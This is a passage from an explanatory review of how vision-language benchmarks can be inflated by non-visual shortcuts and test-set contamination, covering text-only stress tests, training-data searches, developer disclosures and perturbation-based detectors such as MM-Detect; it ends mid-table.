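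Between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 68% to 81% with images but fell from 50% to 45% without them. The same pattern appeared on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Better recall of the question text probably does not explain the rise, because it should have raised both scores. It could still be the explanation if Gemini-3-Pro declined to answer more often when the image was missing. Better use of the images would produce this pattern, but so would training on the test items with their images attached.

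## Text-only models trained on a benchmark's own questions

Researchers train a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and answers and test it on the rest. This measures how well a model can answer without images after learning the habits of the people or programs that wrote the questions. Because the model has never seen the test questions, any improvement must come from patterns they share with the training questions. The result describes the benchmark rather than any released vision-language model. Removing the images when testing a finished model shows only what that model can already answer from the text.

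The design comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers trained on the second sentence alone still beat random guessing.

### An invented example

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions about photographs, with four options each. The right answers come from people's descriptions of the photos, and a language model wrote the wrong ones and kept them short. One question asks what a man is holding, and the options are "a phone", "a cup", "a blue umbrella with a wooden handle" and "a book". In 60 of the questions, the right answer is the longest option.

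The tester randomly splits the questions into five groups of 20, called folds, and trains a simple text classifier on four of them. The longest option is right in about 48 of those 80 questions, so the classifier learns to give it a probability of 60% and to split the other 40% equally among the three shorter options. On the fifth fold, it always picks the longest option and gets about 12 of 20 right, where random guessing would get 5. It does this without the photos and without having been trained on these 20 questions. The tester repeats the process until each fold has been the test fold once.

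The classifier's accuracy is 60%, but the average probability it assigns to the right answer is 41% (0.6 on 60 of the questions and 0.133 on the other 40). Chance is 25% on both measures, so the shortcut looks about twice as large when measured by accuracy (35 points above chance) as when measured by probability (16 points).

The designer could repair the benchmark by deleting questions that are easy for the classifier. Deleting 20 of the 60 leaves 80 questions, and the longest option is right in half of them. If the designer deleted all 60, the longest option would never be right, and a classifier that had learned to avoid it would guess among the other three and score 33%. Deleting questions in small batches and retraining the classifier after each batch is therefore safer.

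### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test. They split a benchmark at random into five folds and train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and answers in four of them. They make one pass through the questions and adjust only a small set of added weights. The model then answers the questions in the fifth fold, and they repeat the process until each fold has been used for testing.

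Each question x receives a bias score, s(x). For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability the model gives to the right option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. For questions with numerical answers, it measures how close the model's number is to the right one. To separate what the model learned from the benchmark from what it already knew, Brown and colleagues compare the average with the same model's score before training:

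learned gain = average score after training on the other folds − average score before training

They ran the test on five benchmarks. VSI-Bench has questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and CV-Bench has questions about counts, positions and distances in images. Most questions in both come from templates. The gains in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

| | Before training | After training | Learned gain |
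|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (validation, multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance without images on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and MMStar (24.2). Training on each benchmark's own questions added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. Testing the model only before training would not have revealed this difference.

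Some of the patterns behind the large gains are easy to see. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, on hand-made features of the questions. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the typical size of that kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size well without the video.

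The published gains have shrunk since the paper first appeared. The first version, from November 2025, reported "pervasive non-visual biases" in four benchmarks, including MMMU. The project's web page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, still lists gains of 33.3 points on CV-Bench, 31.4 on VSI-Bench, 8.6 on MMMU and 6.4 on VideoMME. Those gains are in accuracy, so the later switch to average probability may explain part of the drop. The CV-Bench gain also varies between about 13 and 18 points across repeated training runs. The contrast between template-based benchmarks and MMMU appears in both versions and is more reliable than any single figure.

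### What the result means for MMMU

MMMU's questions seem to have little common style for a model to learn, which is plausible because more than 50 students collected them from many different books and websites. Training still raised the model's accuracy on MMMU by 5.4 points, even though the average probability it gave the right answer fell slightly. Both can happen if training makes the model less confident overall. Part of the gain may come from learning which option letter is most often right, since always choosing that letter beats random choice by nearly five points on this set.

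Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success without images to knowledge from pretraining, mainly because of this result. If a shared style accounted for much of that success, Qwen2-7B should have learned some of it from the other folds. The researchers also point out that giving the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision a larger language component raised its MMMU score more than turning on its vision did.

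Neither finding rules out text contamination. If GPT-4o had memorized MMMU questions during pretraining, its score without images would rise, but Qwen2-7B's gain from training would stay the same. Larger language models also tend to memorize more of their training text.

The small gain is also weaker evidence than the large ones. Brown and colleagues used 847 multiple-choice questions and trained on fewer than 700 of them in each round, or about 23 per subject. They describe such a result as a lower bound, because a stronger model might show a larger gain. The answers to MMMU's 10,500 test questions are now public, so a repeat could train on more than ten times as much text.

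MM-Vet is too small for this method. Four folds would contain about 174 questions, spread over 16 combinations of abilities. Its answers are also free text, so the multiple-choice scoring doesn't work. SEED-Bench would suit the method much better because it has 19,242 multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT wrote most of them, and the video questions combine right answers from human labels with wrong options from ChatGPT, as in the invented example. Brown and colleagues did not test SEED-Bench, so the size of any such shortcut is unknown.

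### Removing the questions with the strongest cues

The researchers also propose a fix called Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes the batch of questions with the highest bias scores, retrains the text-only model on the rest, and repeats until it reaches a set limit. If the fix works well, it should widen the gap between a vision-language model's scores with and without the images more than deleting the same number of random questions would.

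When Brown and colleagues removed 100 questions from MMMU, the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random removals of the same size. On VSI-Bench, pruning within each type of question widened the gap for one trained model from 12.4 points to between 14.1 and 14.7. The researchers' handwritten filters widened it to 16.7 points but removed 54% of the questions.

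The choice of scoring model strongly affects which questions the method removes. Of the 200 VSI-Bench questions that the language model ranked as most biased, 68 were also among the 1,000 that the random forest ranked highest, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

Testing on text alone also misses cues in the images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) trained classifiers on benchmarks that check whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions. On MM-UPD, a classifier given only the text could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 90% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. On TUBench, the text-only figure was 69%, but a classifier given only the images reached 99.7% in one category. TUBench's unanswerable questions about tables were made by blanking out cells, which left a visible trace.

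### The chest X-ray model that saw no X-rays

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 questions in the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on the remaining text. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier vision-language models they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions during pretraining.

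The way ReXVQA was made helps explain this. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn radiology reports into about 696,000 multiple-choice questions, without using the X-rays. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions, and the two sets have nearly the same mix of tasks. More than a third of the questions in each set concern findings that are absent. Radiologists tend to rule out the same few problems in their reports, such as a collapsed lung, so a model could learn which absences they usually mention. Pal and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their comparison to avoid giving any model an advantage, but another model could still learn the patterns in GPT-4o's questions from the training set.

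The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds because the human readers in Pal and colleagues' study were three residents, doctors still in specialist training. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases. They averaged 70.9%, so if the text-only model's lead of more than 10% is in percentage points, it scored above 80%, higher than the best resident. It also took first place on the benchmark, where the best vision-language model in Pal and colleagues' tests had scored 83.2%. But the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style. Some of what it learned may have been real medical frequencies rather than quirks of wording. The experiment does not separate the two, but it does show that a model can score high on ReXVQA, even above the residents, without any ability to read an X-ray.

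### Whether released models use the shortcuts

A released model does not necessarily use a shortcut that a specially trained model can find. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference. They took examples that a model could label correctly from one sentence alone and edited the other sentence so that the right label changed. Models trained on both sentences could still use the edited sentence, even when a cue in the unedited sentence pointed strongly to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covered more tasks and datasets and found that whether models rely on such cues depends on the task and the data.

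There is direct evidence that option length matters for vision-language models. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six sets of medical questions, including MMMU's health and medicine questions. A program given only the options and some basic information about them beat chance on all six, though by a fairly small margin on the MMMU questions. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 edit the options in 306 questions from across the sets where the right answer was unusually long or specific, to remove the difference. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often.

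This suggests that models use length as a cue, although some edits may also have made a wrong option more convincing. The 6.6 points apply only to questions chosen for this flaw, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) likewise reports that models favor longer options, often against the visual evidence when the differences in the image are subtle.

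Models can also differ widely in how much they use the image to answer the same questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that received the images. One system answered yes whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but repeated about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right.

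### Learning a style without seeing the test

A developer can benefit from these patterns without training a model on any test questions. If a benchmark has a public training set, the training questions usually come from the same writers, templates or language model as the test questions. A model trained on them learns which answers are common and what right options tend to look like. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the broader practice of using knowledge of a test during training "training on the test task". They distinguish it from contamination and don't regard it as misconduct, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models trained this way to different degrees.

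Two experiments with video questions show how large the effect can be. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates but about different rooms. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 57,000 questions about clips from Something-Something-v2, a collection that SEED-Bench also draws on. They tested it on held-out questions of the same kind and on Perception Test, a video benchmark with a different question format. The table gives scores in percent before and after training.

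| Test questions | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 36.7 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 44.7 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 49.1 → 89.6 | 19.3 → 49.8 |
| Perception Test | 61.1 → 61.1 | 21.3 → 38.3 |

On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on seeing the video. On Something-Something-v2, the model also got better at using the video, since the gap between its scores with and without it grew by 10 points. But on Perception Test, its score with the video did not improve.

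Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this. Before training, they removed every question that the original model answered correctly from the text alone in three attempts. This filter pushed the starting text-only scores below chance, so part of the later rise is a return to chance. The rise above chance shows that filtering out questions a model can already answer doesn't remove patterns it has yet to learn. The effect was already substantial after training on 1,000 questions.

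A model that has memorized test items loses its advantage on new questions, even ones from the same source, while a model that has learned the benchmark's style keeps its advantage unless the new questions are written differently. New questions made with the old templates can therefore reveal memorization but not a learned style.

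## Searches of training data for benchmark images and questions

Anyone with access to a model's training data can look for contamination directly by searching the data for the benchmark's questions and images. Removing the images or training a text-only model gives only indirect evidence. A search can find the leaked items themselves, but the result depends on which data researchers search and what they count as a match.

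### How the searches work

Text searches usually look for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. *LMMs-Eval* (2024) uses sequences of 8 to 13 words, as is common practice. It ignores sequences that occur more than ten times in the training data, since matching such a common phrase is weak evidence that a particular question leaked. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) instead looks for exact copies in a large web crawl, ignoring only capitalization and punctuation. It also separates copies of a question alone from copies that include the answer, which a model could learn to repeat.

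Even a long match between a benchmark question and training text may not reveal the answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) searched a collection of educational web pages for the longest string it shared with each of 44,000 questions from text-only benchmarks. Most questions had no significant overlap. A few benchmarks, including the exam collection MMLU, had some questions with very high overlap, but the matching passage did not always make the right answer clear.

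Images are harder to match, because a copy may have a different size, crop or file format. One solution is a perceptual hash, a short code computed from a picture's coarse visual pattern. Two copies of a picture get nearly the same code even if someone has resized or compressed one of them. Another solution is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces to describe an image. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

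cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Which images score as similar depends on the network. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so two different photos of a dog on a rug can get a high score. SSCD is a network for recognizing edited copies, and *FineVision* (2025) uses it to remove test images from a large open training set. *LMMs-Eval* got clearer results by turning each image into a sequence of codes and searching for eight matching codes in a row, as if they were words. A match of that length covers about a quarter of the picture. It found duplicate images, similar images and similar questions in the training data for the LLaVA models.

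*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a paper from DatologyAI, explains that an image match or a text match alone can mislead. Datasets often reuse images with different questions, so the text paired with a matching image may not help a model on the test. Stock questions such as "What is the title of this chart?" appear with thousands of unrelated charts, so a matching question may have a different answer.

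### SEED-Bench's images in public collections

In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched three public collections of captioned images (LAION-100M, CC3M and COCO-Caption) for images from SEED-Bench and two similar benchmarks, MMBench and MME. They counted a benchmark image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to a training image was above 0.9, a threshold they chose after pilot experiments. For each match, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the training image's caption revealed the answer to the benchmark question. If it did, they counted the item as image-text contamination.

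The highest rates were 84.46% for images and 33.13% for images with text. The paper's text does not identify the benchmark and collection that produced each one, so neither figure can safely be attributed to SEED-Bench.

The highest image overlap, 84.46%, most likely comes from comparing SEED-Bench with CC3M, because Li and colleagues took all of SEED-Bench's still images from CC3M. The overlap is therefore a result of the benchmark's design, and a complete search should find every one of those images. The figure may be below 100% because CC3M is a list of web links, some of which stop working over time. The count may also have included SEED-Bench's videos, which come from other datasets.

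A model trained on CC3M has probably seen many of SEED-Bench's images, but CC3M does not include the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues considered CC3M's captions too noisy to use, so they had language models write the questions from new descriptions of the images. CC3M pairs each image only with a short caption from the web. A model might learn from that caption which animal is in a picture, which would answer one of the simpler questions, but probably not how many people are in the background. It would also have to remember the caption among millions of others.

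The 33.13% figure comes closer to measuring leaked answers, but GPT-4 may judge that a caption gives away an answer when common sense would have been enough. Giving GPT-4 the captions of unrelated images would show how often this happens. The caption may also belong to an image that is only similar to the one in the benchmark. The paper does not say whether the 33.13% is a share of all questions or only of those with a matching image.

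Yang and colleagues argue that the real problem could be worse, because developers train on far more than 100 million images. A larger collection would contain more copies, but also more lookalikes. The team used its results to argue for benchmarks whose images and wording keep changing.

Manual checks can show that few of a search's candidate matches are real copies. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) compared 25,417 test images with CC3M and two other web collections, using benchmarks that ask a model to match images with captions. Its search produced 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images, or 0.06% of the test images. Removing them changed the average scores of the three models tested by no more than 0.02 points. These benchmarks did not take their images from CC3M, so the low rate is not evidence about SEED-Bench.

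### A filter that requires both matches

DatologyAI's paper compares models trained on a carefully selected version of a dataset with models trained on the unselected version. The team filtered all its training data against 62 evaluations to keep leaked test items from distorting the comparison. The filter treats a training document as leaked only if both its image and its text match a benchmark item.

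It first compares embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and looks for a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with any benchmark image. If it finds one, it goes on to the text. It joins each benchmark question to its answer, splits the result into sequences of four words (three if the text has fewer than ten words), and calculates:

text containment = number of the item's sequences found in the training document / number of sequences in the item

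The filter removes a document if it contains at least 80% of any benchmark item's sequences. A complete copy of an item therefore scores 100%, even inside a long explanation. Each item joins the question to its answer, so some sequences span both. A document with the same stock question but a different answer would be less likely to contain those sequences.

For example, SEED-Bench includes the question "Where is the dog located in the living room?" If the answer is "On the rug", the question and answer together have 12 words and nine four-word sequences. The training documents in the table are invented.

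| Training document | Same image? | Text containment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and answer, copied into a longer explanation | Yes | 100% | Remove |
| The same question about another dog, with the answer "On the sofa" | No | 89% | Keep |
| The caption "A dog sleeping on the rug in the living room" | Yes | 11% | Keep |

The question about another dog has the wrong answer, but its text is similar enough to meet the threshold for removal, and only the image check prevents it from being removed. The filter also keeps the caption, because it gives the right answer in different words. Yang and colleagues would probably count that caption as image-text contamination, while DatologyAI considers a benchmark image with different text to be legitimate training material. Overlap rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

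The thresholds also vary by benchmark. DatologyAI lowered the text threshold for some benchmarks after trying values between 0.4 and 1.0 and having a language model check samples of the flagged pairs. Other benchmarks, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, have no usable text. For these, the filter uses only the image and requires a similarity of at least 0.995. Most benchmarks about scenes and spatial relations are in this group.

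The filter removed 0.19% of the training documents, which would be roughly 19,000 in a collection of 10 million samples, about the size DatologyAI started with. VQA-v2 (0.071%) and MathVista (0.064%) had the most matches, and both share image sources with common training datasets. The five benchmarks with separate figures do not include MMMU, MM-Vet or SEED-Bench.

These percentages are shares of the training data, so they don't measure how much of any benchmark leaked. The 19,000 documents could contain thousands of different test items or many copies of a few. Even a small share of the training data can cover a large part of a benchmark. For example, all 900 of MMMU's validation items would make up only 0.009% of 10 million samples.

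DatologyAI acknowledges that the filter cannot remove what the base language model memorized during pretraining. The comparison between the two training sets is still fair, because the models trained on each start from the same Qwen3 language models. But text contamination could raise the absolute scores.

### An audit of medical benchmarks

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) inspected their image matches by hand and tested their methods for false alarms. They audited four open vision-language models on three benchmarks: VQA-RAD, PathVQA and SLAKE-En, the English part of SLAKE. To look for the benchmark images, they searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers. They set the threshold so that only 1% of those figures matched another figure in the collection. The table shows how often the search flagged a match using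 two versions of the SigLIP image encoder.

| | Smaller encoder (B-16) | Larger encoder (SO400M) |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE-En | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| VQA-RAD | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 paintings | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 everyday photographs | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives rates of 19.8% for SLAKE and under 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but these figures come from different encoders. With the same encoder, SLAKE's rate is four to five times VQA-RAD's. SLAKE's rate is also based on few images. The smaller encoder flagged 19 and the larger one four, for a total of 20 different images.

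Xu and colleagues compared all 20 images with their closest matches. Each pair showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but at least 19 of the 20 pairs showed different patients. Chest X-rays look more alike than paintings or photographs do, which is why the search flagged none of the paintings or photographs. SLAKE seems to draw on sources similar to those of the published figures, but there is little sign of copied images. The models also did not consistently assign higher probability to the right answers on the affected questions.

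To look for leaked text, the researchers compared the probability each model gave a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probabilities it gave them in 10,000 random orders. A model trained on the published file may give the published order a higher probability. VQA-RAD showed no sign of leakage for any model. On SLAKE-En, Qwen2.5-VL gave the published order a higher probability (p = 0.0005), and this result remained significant at the 5% level after correction for the 27 tests in the audit.

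LLaVA-OneVision also favored the published order on PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented medical training. Xu and colleagues concluded that the order itself caused the preference, probably because the file groups questions by source slide.

OmniMedVQA gave the strongest result. The four models and a fifth, MedGemma, all favored the published order on 4,999 questions from a public copy of the benchmark, while BLIP-2 did not. Xu and colleagues advise treating this copy as contaminated. The copy is labeled as training data, so developers who trained on it may have done nothing wrong.

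This conclusion calls for some caution because the same five models also reacted when the researchers sorted the questions by answer length, an order that developers are unlikely to have used in training. BLIP-2 reacted to neither order, so it may be less sensitive to order in this dataset, which would make its negative result less reassuring.

BLIP-2 was more clearly useful in exposing a problem with likelihood scores. These scores measure how expected an answer is to a model, on the assumption that a model finds familiar text less surprising. Xu and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the others:

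excess = model's score − median score of the other models

CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had a very large excess on about 24% of the SLAKE-En questions, far above the researchers' warning level of 5%. The two models also had the same 25 most suspicious questions. The researchers first took this as a sign that both had trained on the same leaked data. When they added BLIP-2 to the comparison, it had a very large excess on nearly 20% of the questions and the same 25 most suspicious questions.

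The likely explanation is that these models generally give higher scores to short, predictable answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ. Two other models in the group gave low scores throughout, which pulled the median down and made the high-scoring models look suspicious. In a simulation with no contamination, this effect alone gave a model a very large excess on 30.7% of the questions. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against using these scores without an outside baseline, meaning a model that is very unlikely to have seen the benchmark.

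Their recommendation of VQA-RAD as the safer of the three benchmarks applies only to contamination, since its yes/no questions still make guessing easy.

### What developers disclose

Most outsiders have to search public collections because they can't see what a model was trained on. Finding a benchmark's images in LAION or in medical papers shows that a developer could have collected them, but not that a given model learned from them.

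*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) looked for overlap between benchmarks and training data by reading developers' technical reports and noting which datasets they named. It records a partial or complete overlap with ScienceQA for InternVL2, whose fine-tuning data includes that dataset. For LLaVA-1.5, it records only a possible overlap with two captioning benchmarks. This method can't show which items were in the training data. For example, a developer may have used only ScienceQA's training split. The paper also notes that developers may alter benchmark data before training on it, which makes copies harder to match even when the training set is public.

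A few developers search their own data and report what they find. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) covers a model available only to selected partners. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic filtered images from the training data using perceptual hashes but still expected some leakage. It then searched the pretraining data for distinctive answer texts and benchmark images, and found most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro.

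The MMMU-Pro images entered the training data through textbooks and homework sites, according to *Section 6*, another page of the same summary. This fits MMMU's origins in textbooks and websites. It is more worrying than finding SEED-Bench's images in CC3M, because a homework site may show the original question and a worked solution next to the figure. The summary gives no count of how often they appeared together.

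Anthropic altered 100 CharXiv items, and the model scored slightly higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (83.2%). With 100 items the margin of error is about 7 points, so this result is evidence against a large benefit from memorization, but the test could miss a small one. For MMMU-Pro, Anthropic considered it too hard to write new versions of equal difficulty. It left the score out of the card because it couldn't estimate the effect of the leak.

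Outside testers such as Vals AI continued to publish MMMU-Pro scores for later Claude models. The leak found for Mythos Preview doesn't show how much, if at all, leaked data raised those scores, because the later models may have had different training data and a model may have seen an image without learning the answer. Anthropic's public page on Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, describes the pretraining data as "large, diverse datasets", which is too general to settle the question.

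When training data is closed, outsiders have to take even a detailed disclosure on trust. They can't check how many images make up "a large fraction", how much a copy could differ from the original before the search missed it, or whether the answers appeared with the images. If a developer publishes an MMMU score without mentioning a search, readers can't tell whether it searched and found nothing or didn't search.

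## Detectors tried on models contaminated on purpose

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can look for signs of contamination in its answers. Several teams have built detectors for this, but these detectors are hard to test when nobody outside the company knows which models saw the benchmark. Researchers therefore contaminate an open model themselves. They train it on a benchmark's test items, keep a clean copy, and run the detector on both. Because they know which copy saw the test items, they can count missed leaks and false alarms.

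Most of these detectors use a perturbation, a controlled change to a benchmark item, and check whether the model's score drops. A model that memorized the item may fail the changed version, which a model that understands the item should still answer correctly.

### Shuffled options and masked words

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* presents MM-Detect, a framework with two tests. One, for multiple-choice questions, shuffles the options so that the right answer always moves to a new position. A model that has only learned that the answer is B will get the question wrong.

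The other test, for image captions, hides one noun, verb or adjective and asks the model to fill it in, given the image. A correct answer is weak evidence of memorization, because the missing word may name something in the picture. MM-Detect therefore also translates the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, and hides a word in the new version. If the model can complete the original caption but not the reworded one, it may have memorized the original.

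Both tests give the same two measures:

change in score = score after the perturbation − score before it

share of items lost = items answered correctly before but not after / all items

A clearly negative change suggests that much of the benchmark leaked. The share of items lost is meant to catch leaks of individual items, which might not show in the total if there are gains on other items.

The MM-Detect team trained several copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with test items added to the instruction-tuning data. Some copies got 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, and others got 1,000 items from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark. The team placed these items early, in the middle or late in the training data. The table gives scores in percent and changes in points.

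| | ScienceQA, original | ScienceQA, shuffled | Change on ScienceQA | Change on NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 61.4 | 61.5 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Early leak | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 | −5.5 |
| Middle leak | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 | −3.4 |
| Late leak | 70.2 | 66.9 | −3.3 | −6.1 |

The contaminated models' scores all dropped more than the clean model's. But the leak had raised the ScienceQA score by 9.0 points on average, and 5.9 of those points remained after shuffling, so the test exposed only about a third of the gain. The models had mostly learned what the right answers said, or how to handle such questions, rather than where the answers appeared. The caption test exposed a larger share, since only 1.1 of the 5.2 points gained on NoCaps remained after rewording.

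Weaker leaks were harder to detect. When the team added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set instead of its test set, the test score rose by 2.9 points, but the change after shuffling was only −0.5.

### How much of a change is noise

Even a clean model gives some different answers after a shuffle, so its score moves a little by luck. The size of this noise depends on how many items change from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

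standard error of the change = √((lost + gained − (gained − lost)²) / n)

Here, lost and gained are shares of the n items. After shuffling, the released version of LLaVA-1.5 lost 10.5% of the 1,340 ScienceQA test items and gained 11.8%. The standard error is therefore √((0.105 + 0.118 − 0.013²) / 1,340) = 0.013, or 1.3 points, and the 95% margin is about ±2.5 points.

MM-Detect's scale is much finer than that. A drop of at least 0.2 points counts as "minor" contamination, at least 1.6 points as "partial" and at least 2.9 points as "severe". With a standard error of 1.3 points, a clean model with no real sensitivity to option order would show a drop of 0.2 points or more about 44% of the time. The middle leak in the table counts as only partial, although that model had trained on every test question.

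The share of items lost also tends to be high for models that guess, which is another weakness. A model guessing among four options gets 25% right the first time and then misses three quarters of those, so it loses about 19% of the items without having memorized any. Of the twelve released models tested, fuyu-8b lost the most on MMStar (17.7%). Its initial score was only 28.2%, so guessing explains this loss well.

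The change in score after shuffling the options would be less noisy on a larger benchmark. If answers changed as often as they did on ScienceQA, the standard error of that change would be about 0.3 points on all of SEED-Bench and 1.6 points on MMMU's 900-question validation set. Option shuffling could therefore detect a moderate effect on SEED-Bench, but only a large one on the MMMU validation set. It does not apply to MM-Vet, which has no options.

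### Twelve released models

The MM-Detect team tested nine open models and three commercial ones: GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. It concluded that contamination was widespread, and worse in commercial models and on older benchmarks. The results support these claims much less than the conclusion suggests.

Across the ScienceQA training set, the ScienceQA test set and MMStar, 13 of the 36 results count as at least minor contamination, which is roughly what noise alone would produce. Only Claude-3.5-Sonnet's drop of 5.3 points on the ScienceQA training questions (standard error 1.1) is clearly larger than its margin of error. The 1.2-point drop for idefics2-8b on the same questions is borderline.

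Claude-3.5-Sonnet's drop is probably real, but it isn't necessarily a sign of memorization. Models often favor certain option positions, so a shuffle can lower or raise their scores depending on where the right answers end up. On MMStar, shuffling raised Yi-VL-6B's score by 5.2 points, far more than noise would explain, and memorizing the original order can't explain a gain. Making each letter the right answer as often after the shuffle as before would remove much of this effect.

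InternVL2 is a useful check because its fine-tuning data includes ScienceQA. Its score changed by −0.3 points on the training questions and +0.8 on the test questions, and it lost fewer items than any other model (2.0% and 1.7%). A model that has learned a benchmark's content thoroughly can answer its questions with the options in any order.

The caption results also don't show that older benchmarks leaked more. The team included Vintage, a recent collection of captioned artworks, expecting little leakage. But the two largest drops were on Vintage, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini-1.5-Pro. The largest drop on the much older COCO captions was GPT-4o's 3.7 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

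### Leaks from text pretraining

The team also looked for text contamination in the base language models. It gave six of them MMStar's questions without images and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The models' scores ranged from 3.4% correct for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. The team took the correct answers as evidence that text from the benchmark had leaked into pretraining, assuming that the instruction prevented lucky guesses.

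A check on LLaMA2-7B casts doubt on that assumption. Without the instruction, the model scored 44.8% on 1,000 questions. With it, the model declined to answer 238 questions, and the number of correct answers fell by 192. If the model had been guessing at random on those 238 questions, it would have got only about 60 right. The instruction must therefore have suppressed or changed many correct answers that were not lucky guesses. The 44.8% is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results, in which the best text-only model scored 26.4% on MMStar.

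Even with the instruction, LLaMA2-7B was right on about 34% of the questions it answered, which is above chance. Leaked text is only one possible explanation, as with any score obtained without images. The ranking of the six models may also reflect how willing each was to guess.

The team reports that vision-language models tended to lose a larger share of items when their base language models scored higher. The correlation in its table is about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with six models.

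### Redrawing the image

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) alter an item's image so that a different option becomes correct, which makes the item harder for a model that relies on memory.

The first step is to pick one of the wrong options at random as the new answer. In the paper's example, a road sign shows a speed limit of 35, and the new answer is 45. GPT-4o then receives the question, the old answer and the new one, and writes a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer would be right. The image generator Flux draws that picture, guided by ControlNet, an add-on that uses the outlines of the original image to keep the overall scene the same. People check the results and keep only the items with one clear answer.

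Each model answers the original and the altered items, and a lower score on the altered items counts as a sign of contamination. The original answer is never correct for the altered item, so a model that repeats an answer it has memorized will get the altered item wrong.

Park and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, both with 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on all of MMStar for one to three passes (epochs) through the data. Some runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and others trained the model's own weights. The table shows accuracy in percent on the MMStar items that remained after the check.

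| | Original items | Altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
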